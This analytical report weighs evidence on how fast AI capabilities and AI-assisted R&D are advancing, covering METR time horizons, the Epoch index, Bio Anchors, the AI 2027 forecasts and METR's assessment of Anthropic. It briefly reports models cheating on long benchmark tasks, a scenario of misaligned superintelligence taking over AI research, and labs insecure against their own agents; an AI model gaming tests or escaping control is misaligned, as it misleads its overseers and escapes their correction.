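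The choice of tasks matters much more. Most of METR's tasks are private, and on those alone Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from four public tasks in machine-learning research, where Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of problem. With the lower horizon, the doubling time from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 122 days.

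Errors in the task lengths probably inflate the result too. METR simulated adding more errors, then extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons with perfect data. This suggested that the best models' horizons should be about 30% lower, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The seven-month trend is about right only if the private-task figure is used for Opus 4.6's horizon and that figure should also be reduced by close to 60%. Progress on METR's tasks was therefore almost certainly faster than the 2025 paper's trend, but it is much less certain that the horizon was four times the prediction.

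### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the tasks close to it in length. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR has human times for only five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are also more likely to be too high.

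When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. METR tested this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more success on long tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

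METR has too few long tasks to measure Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon precisely. The model's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. If its curve had the same slope as Opus 4.6's, its 50% horizon would be about 31 hours, longer than any task in the suite. A steeper curve would give a lower number.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

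The suite has become outdated quickly. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the tasks behind its first calculations mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged version had been public for just over three months when METR posted the 16-hour notice. Replacing tasks allows measurement to continue, but it also changes the results. When METR switched suites, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes with no change to the model itself, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The software that runs the tests also affects the results. On the original tasks, o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes under the new software and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The new values are generally within the old intervals, but lower scores for old models and higher scores for new ones make the trend steeper.

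In a METR (2026) note on the limits of the time horizon measure, one of the original paper's main authors reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the length of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The author has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and trusts the long-run slope more. An error of that size could badly distort a one-year trend but would barely change one covering six years and several orders of magnitude.

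### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the case for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also shows an acceleration. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that growth in the best score nearly doubled around April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to roughly 15. Growth has stayed near the higher rate since. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used a best score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year in its model.

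The two measures show roughly the same speed-up in progress. When the index rises 8 points a year and the time horizon doubles every 213 days, each doubling corresponds to about 5 points on the index. At 15 points a year and a doubling time of 97 days, it corresponds to about 4 points. The measures differ more after the change, as the index has risen at a fairly steady rate since April 2024, while Greenblatt's estimates had the doubling time still getting shorter between 2024 and 2025.

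This difference may arise partly because the two measures cover different skills. An index that averages over many skills will show less acceleration than a test of the skill improving fastest. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a program can mark, and AI companies can train models on such tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about four. Horizons on tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. METR's note estimates that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

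Measuring AI capability by time horizon could also make progress appear to accelerate. An AI that could do any task a human can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If capability rises steadily towards that point, the horizon has to grow faster and faster, even though the underlying progress hasn't sped up. This could already be happening, but nobody knows at what level of capability the effect would begin.

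The Epoch index has weaknesses too, because any composite depends on what goes into it. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that two models released in autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tie on the Epoch index but are three points apart on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis.

These measures suggest that AI has improved faster since 2024 than the earlier trends implied. The time horizons show this only for checkable software tasks, but the index shows it for a broader set of benchmarks. The index gives little sign that progress accelerated further between 2024 and August 2026. However, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found faster progress on well-specified tests at that company, and METR attributed most of the speedup to help from AI.

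### Bio Anchors

A trend line gives a date for human-level AI only if someone decides what value counts as human-level. Ajeya Cotra tried to get that value from biology in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report, usually known as Bio Anchors, uses "transformative" to mean AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

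She first estimated the computation needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Her low comparison was the computation a human brain does while growing up, which is about 10^24 operations (10^15 per second for about 10^9 seconds). Her high comparison was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Between these were estimates based on the likely size of a brain-like neural network and the amount of data it would need. She weighted each estimate and combined them into a probability distribution.

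She then projected spending on the largest training run, S(t), the number of operations a dollar would buy, F(t), and the number of operations required, R(t), which falls as algorithms improve. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

S(t) × F(t) ≥ R(t).

The median date was about 2050.

It is too early to check that median, but some of its inputs can be checked. Cotra expected a single training run to cost about a billion dollars around 2025, which was the right order of magnitude. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, it had halved about every eight months. Over five years, the requirement falls by a factor of about 180 at that rate, compared with a factor of four if it halves every two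 and a half years. Correcting this input alone would make her median date years earlier.

The biological comparisons are harder to assess because no benchmark result shows which one was right. They span 17 orders of magnitude, so the median depended largely on the weights Cotra chose.

Cotra was among the first to conclude that the date was too late, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing what a simple reading of the evidence would imply, not giving a new median, but that reading is far earlier than 2050.

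### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a detailed story, *AI 2027*, in which AI agents improve until they take over AI research. By the end of 2027 in the story, there is a superintelligence that does not share human goals. The story gives dates and numbers, so readers can compare it with events.

The scenario was faster than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder (an AI slightly stronger than the project's later "Automated Coder") was 2030. The timelines model he worked on gave December 2028, but he chose a later date to allow for mistakes in the model. He now thinks his date looks more accurate than the model's.

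The AI Futures Project, which several of the scenario's authors run, compares the pace of real events with the scenario's. At a pace of 75%, events that take nine months in the scenario take 12 months in reality. In April 2026, it put the pace at roughly 65%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which quantities are included and how they are combined. Daniel Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60% would have meant early 2028.

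Some of the rise since April may come from changes in the grading. By August the authors had dropped several old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, and had started grading AI's effect on software research separately for public and internal models.

A single figure for pace also hides large differences between parts of the scenario. Second Thoughts, a blog, points out that in the 65% grading, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to the predictions, but they are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the prediction, and one of the graders said in a reply that it had since exceeded the scenario's figure.

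The authors also list predictions that failed. In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026. The authors think they would probably have heard if this had happened. The largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI. The authors also doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are as secure as the scenario's fictional leading company, since neither is secure against its own AI agents. The scenario did better on China's distance from the frontier. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind, and one analysis using the Epoch index puts the gap at about seven months.

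### The AI Futures Project's median dates

The project also publishes dates from a mathematical model alongside the grades. The original version used METR's time horizons to work out how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. METR's note on limitations criticises the model's sensitivity to one assumption, which is how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing that assumption can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to show which value is right.

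In August the project added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the part above one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. That part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

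5 months × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. His full model includes other effects and gives an earlier date.

The starting value, the present uplift, is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, from a METR experiment, while Anthropic employees put their own speed-up at about 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030 and 4 moves it to September 2027.

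The project's median dates for an Automated Coder have moved earlier with each update. The August row also shows each person's 10th to 90th percentile range.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Nov 2027 (Jan 2027 to Apr 2030) | Jan 2030 (Jun 2027 to Oct 2070) | Jan 2029 (Jan 2027 to Jan 2050) |

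Kokotajlo's forecast moved in April partly because he changed his judgement of what an Automated Coder requires. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change brings the forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of the shift in his median. Much of the rest came from faster growth in the measured horizons.

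In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried to choose them before seeing the results, though Lifland did see the output of the simple uplift model before setting his values. They acknowledge that they may have unknowingly steered the results towards their existing views.

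### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the project changed its forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mainly because METR had assessed that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). By their calculation, this put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

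None of their models had predicted this. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%.

The new forecasts are mostly about a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their methods gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

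| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
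| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The five dates are close together, but they are not all independent, because several of the methods draw on data from one company. That company also redacted the most important evidence in METR's assessment.

The February date is the weakest of the five. The authors got it by running their existing model many times and keeping only the simulated futures that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Nearly all were discarded, so the result depends on a small group in which progress was already exceptionally fast. If the model's structure is wrong, its rarest outcomes are a poor guide, and the authors have not settled on why the model failed. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, gives a later date.

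The measurement behind the filter is also very uncertain. Applying the same 80% share to METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI speed-up between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. If it were only 1.2-fold, there would be much less surprise to explain.

"Five months ahead" also measures something different from the 70% to 90% pace in August, because the August grade combined many quantities and the November comparison used only the acceleration due to AI. A closely related quantity had the scenario's worst result in the 65% grading. Either it jumped from far behind to five months ahead within a year, or it was badly measured at least once.

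Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the authors were right to move their dates earlier but is less confident about 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at not far below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the pace of their internal work.

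## Evidence from inside AI companies and from ordinary work

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Public benchmark scores therefore lag behind what the companies know. The scores also provide little evidence of AI R&D acceleration, or how much faster AI improves because its developers use AI in their research. Most of the evidence on that comes from the companies themselves.

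### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's progress was speeding up, and why. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcounts and internal surveys, but Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

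For well-specified tasks, METR estimates the pace in October 2026 at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times is also plausible. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with the estimate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

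Unreleased models have a large effect on this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had given a lower figure, 1.7, in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that data from the newer models account for the difference. The internal models make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Zvi writes that someone could still argue this from the released models alone.

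### How firm the estimate is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, changing that assumption moved the estimate anywhere between 1.1 (almost no acceleration) and 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The blogger Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders partly by using methods that others have already shown to work. METR accepts that Anthropic's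 growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, 1.4 is a better guide than 1.9 to the pace of the whole industry.

Anthropic's index also differs from Epoch AI's. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects it contains more coding tasks and more tasks in which a model acts on its own over many steps. Those are the skills companies can train most easily. METR says its estimate could be too high, partly because the index focuses on checkable tasks. But the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

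Outsiders can check little of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it should. Zvi takes METR to be implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

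Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

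### What people had expected

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about a larger acceleration. The main question was about "effective compute", which combines bigger training runs with better algorithms. A model trained with twice the computation, using methods that need only half as much, counts as a fourfold increase. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were closer, at 20.5% and 18%.

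A doubling at one company does not resolve that question, but it may come closer than "two instead of three" suggests, because the baselines differ. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, just before growth in the Epoch index sped up. However, the index does not measure effective compute, and the survey had only 18 respondents, so it is a rough guide to what informed people thought.

According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The top of Greenblatt's range only just reaches the bottom of METR's.

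Anthropic knew more about the speed-up than it published. In its public risk report in August, it described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In September, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

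The difference between "just under two" and "about two" mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

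These documents are also evidence about whether Anthropic exaggerates. The company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. But its public account in August was too cautious, so evidently not all of its incentives lead it to exaggerate.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas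 and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They do not settle how much AI contributed.

Faster progress does not by itself show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI looked for earlier accelerations by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and testing how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because people had invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no such acceleration.

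Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which it calls the R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure includes work that people supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and only rarely by working alone, with some signs that this would soon change.

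A 26% share does not by itself imply a doubling of speed. Suppose the share referred to working time, Claude did its part instantly, and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To reach a factor of two, AI would also have to speed up a good deal of the work that people still lead, as the interviews suggest it does. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. But a share can't go on multiplying once it nears 100%, so those dates depend on how Todd expects the curve to bend, and the index has existed for only a few months.

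Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer in October was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR gave these polls very little weight, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. Even if the staff were right, someone who sets up an experiment in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait for computers to run it.

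There are good reasons to distrust such answers. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In its February 2026 progress report, METR found that newer models do speed programmers up, but that the trial method had become unreliable.

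Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This may be because people use AI for less valuable tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

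Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain would mean. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be just as happy if it lost all AI assistance and its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author considers this very unlikely, and a twelvefold gain in the same sense would be even harder to believe.

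### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's main objection to the optimistic trend lines draws on data from two other companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates from January to July on real research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its Gemini Argon model. In November, OpenAI extended its series and changed some methods.

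Naam uses these data to calculate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the AI uses. Estimates based on each model's benchmark scores are much longer, at roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

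Part of this gap was predictable, because METR's task times come from people new to a project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. Redwood Research's estimate for randomly chosen work inside AI companies would account for a further factor of two or three. If the two adjustments don't overlap, they explain most of the gap.

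An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose one request in ten is impossible as written. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the AI must then succeed at 89% of the possible ones. With a success curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's, this alone would cut the 80% horizon to less than a third. Naam has tried to correct for such failures and finds that the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions, but the exact horizon in minutes depends heavily on the correction.

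The growth rate of real-task horizons matters more to the forecasts than their current level. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real-task horizons doubled every four months, the rate some recent estimates give for benchmark tasks, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict, so the gap is widening. If that continues, forecasts that use the benchmark trend to measure research ability will become less accurate each year.

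Four months is a short time to judge a trend, especially since OpenAI changed its methods in November. The tasks may also have become harder, because researchers tend to give a better model harder problems, including some they would not have tried with the previous one. If problems that take a person an hour are now harder on average than they were in June, success rates could stay flat while the models improve. Data from real work are less artificial than benchmarks, but nobody holds the difficulty of the work constant.

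The two bodies of evidence also concern different companies. Naam says little about Anthropic because, in his view, it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's research could have sped up while OpenAI's real-task results barely moved. Anthropic's real-task results, which outsiders can't see, might also be much the same as OpenAI's.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that OpenAI's models completed successfully. A researcher who rescues a task with one sentence of advice may still save most of a day, so the models could save a lot of time even if they rarely succeed unaided.

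### From more code to finished work

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree.

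A textbook model shows how such an argument can work. When coding becomes cheaper, people write more code, but each extra piece adds less to the research than the one before. In this model, total output rises by the growth in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding accounted for a third of a researcher's effort to begin with, the result is

8^(1/3) = 2.

A larger share gives a higher figure. Kwa also explicitly assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because AI can easily produce long code.

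In ordinary software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary of their study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so users may have gained even less than the increase in releases suggests. Even when AI speeds up coding, someone must still decide what to build, review the code and get people to use the product.

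Together, those figures mean that 2.8 times the activity came with 1.3 times the releases. If Anthropic's extra code turned into finished work on the same pattern, its eightfold increase in code would yield about 1.7 times as much finished work. The comparison is crude, since a research result is not a software release and merged code has already passed some kind of check. But it shows that an eightfold rise in code is compatible with a gain smaller than the doubling Kwa infers.

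Code that passes an automatic test may also not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code that recent AI agents wrote for the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. This affects the level of a benchmark score more than its growth. If maintainers would have rejected half of all passing solutions in every year, a model that passed twice as many would still have produced twice as many usable ones. The benchmarks would exaggerate the acceleration only if the rejected share were growing, and METR's study does not establish whether it is.

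Research involves more judgement than software repair, and AI has done worse at it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

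Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Anthropic's staff have since had newer models. The result also fits METR's account better than it first appears to, because researchers can work considerably faster if AI does the engineering while they choose the questions and judge the answers, even if no AI can replace them. The result does count against forecasts that treat success on engineering tasks as evidence that AI will soon run whole research programmes.

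### A measurement that could settle the dispute

METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic is probably improving faster on well-specified tasks, though a doubling is less certain. Based on Naam's evidence, it is doubtful that progress in real research is keeping up. Both could be true, but Anthropic's benchmark scores and OpenAI's current data aren't enough to establish whether they are.

The most useful test would be to give successive models the same set of real research tasks. A company could draw a random sample of its past work, record how long its researchers took, and keep the sample out of training. It could then give those tasks to every model since early 2025, including unreleased ones. People who don't know which model did the work would decide whether they would use the result. Researchers tend to give better models harder work, which can hide an improvement, and keeping the tasks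 the same would prevent that.

The two views predict quite different results. Suppose the horizon on this sample had been doubling every six months before October 2025. A year later, it would be four times as long without any acceleration, and 16 times as long if its growth rate had doubled in line with METR's conclusion. Even a noisy measurement should distinguish these if the sample included enough long tasks.

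This would show whether the gains carry over to real research, but not whether AI caused them. To test that, a company would have to withhold its newest model from randomly chosen projects and compare what they achieved with what other projects achieved on the same computing budget. Comparing projects would be better than comparing individual programmers, because a project's results include the delays and dead ends that a faster programmer can't avoid. The experiment would be a considerable burden, since some teams would have to work without the company's best model for months. The test on past tasks would be much easier, and Anthropic could include it in the report McCandlish promised, without revealing how the company trains its models.

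## How much firms, workers and the economy rely on AI

Most statistics on AI in the economy count the firms that say they use it, so they measure adoption rather than dependence. They count a letting agency whose staff tidy up emails with a chatbot the same way as an insurer that has replaced its claims assessors with AI, although the insurer would find it harder to stop. A few figures come closer to measuring dependence, and they suggest that it differs between ordinary firms, particular kinds of work and the economy as a whole.

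### Counting users

The US Census Bureau surveys employers about AI every two weeks. At first it asked whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in "any of its business functions" instead, and the share rose to about 18%. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in AI use.

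Answers to the broader question show steady growth. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) puts the share at 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The share is much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates averages of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50.

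The Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026, after a presidential order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of firms answering yes then fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The drop is poor evidence that firms are giving up AI, because the share answering yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1% among firms that gave a definite answer.

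Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. An October revision covering seven countries raised the figure to 78%, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026). Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small businesses that had been through its training programme used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Much of the difference probably comes from which firms were surveyed and what counted as use. Most US employers are very small, and a firm that used AI last month but not in the past two weeks should answer no to the Census Bureau.

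None of these percentages measures how much a firm uses AI. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. About 55% of workers use AI on the job, most often to look up information, draft text or come up with ideas, according to Census data in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* People did all of these things without AI a few years ago, and most presumably still could.

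### What firms would lose by stopping

Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises a US Chamber of Commerce report in which 78% of small businesses using AI said that limits on access would slow their growth, and 75% said that limits would hurt their profits. Asking about limits on access is the right question, but the answers don't show how much growth or profit firms would lose. A firm whose growth would fall from 5% to 4.9% could truthfully say that limits would slow it. The Chamber also has an interest in a high figure, because it represents businesses in arguments over regulation, and its report highlights their worries about state AI laws.

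A firm may lose less if AI is withdrawn from everyone than if it stops using AI alone, as estimates in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) illustrate. Small businesses that used AI frequently estimated that they saved the equivalent of 16% of revenue by using it instead of paying for outside help, but lost 7% because their customers used AI instead of buying their services. A firm that lost AI while everyone else kept it would therefore be worse off by about 16% of revenue, whereas if everyone lost it, the customers might come back, which would reduce the net loss to about 9%. These figures are owners' guesses and apply only to frequent users, who were 44% of the sample.

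A better survey would ask how long the firm could operate without AI and whether it keeps a fallback, such as staff who still sometimes do the task by hand. Figures on this are hard to find. Changes in staffing are indirect evidence of dependence, because a firm that has let people go can't easily hand the work back to them.

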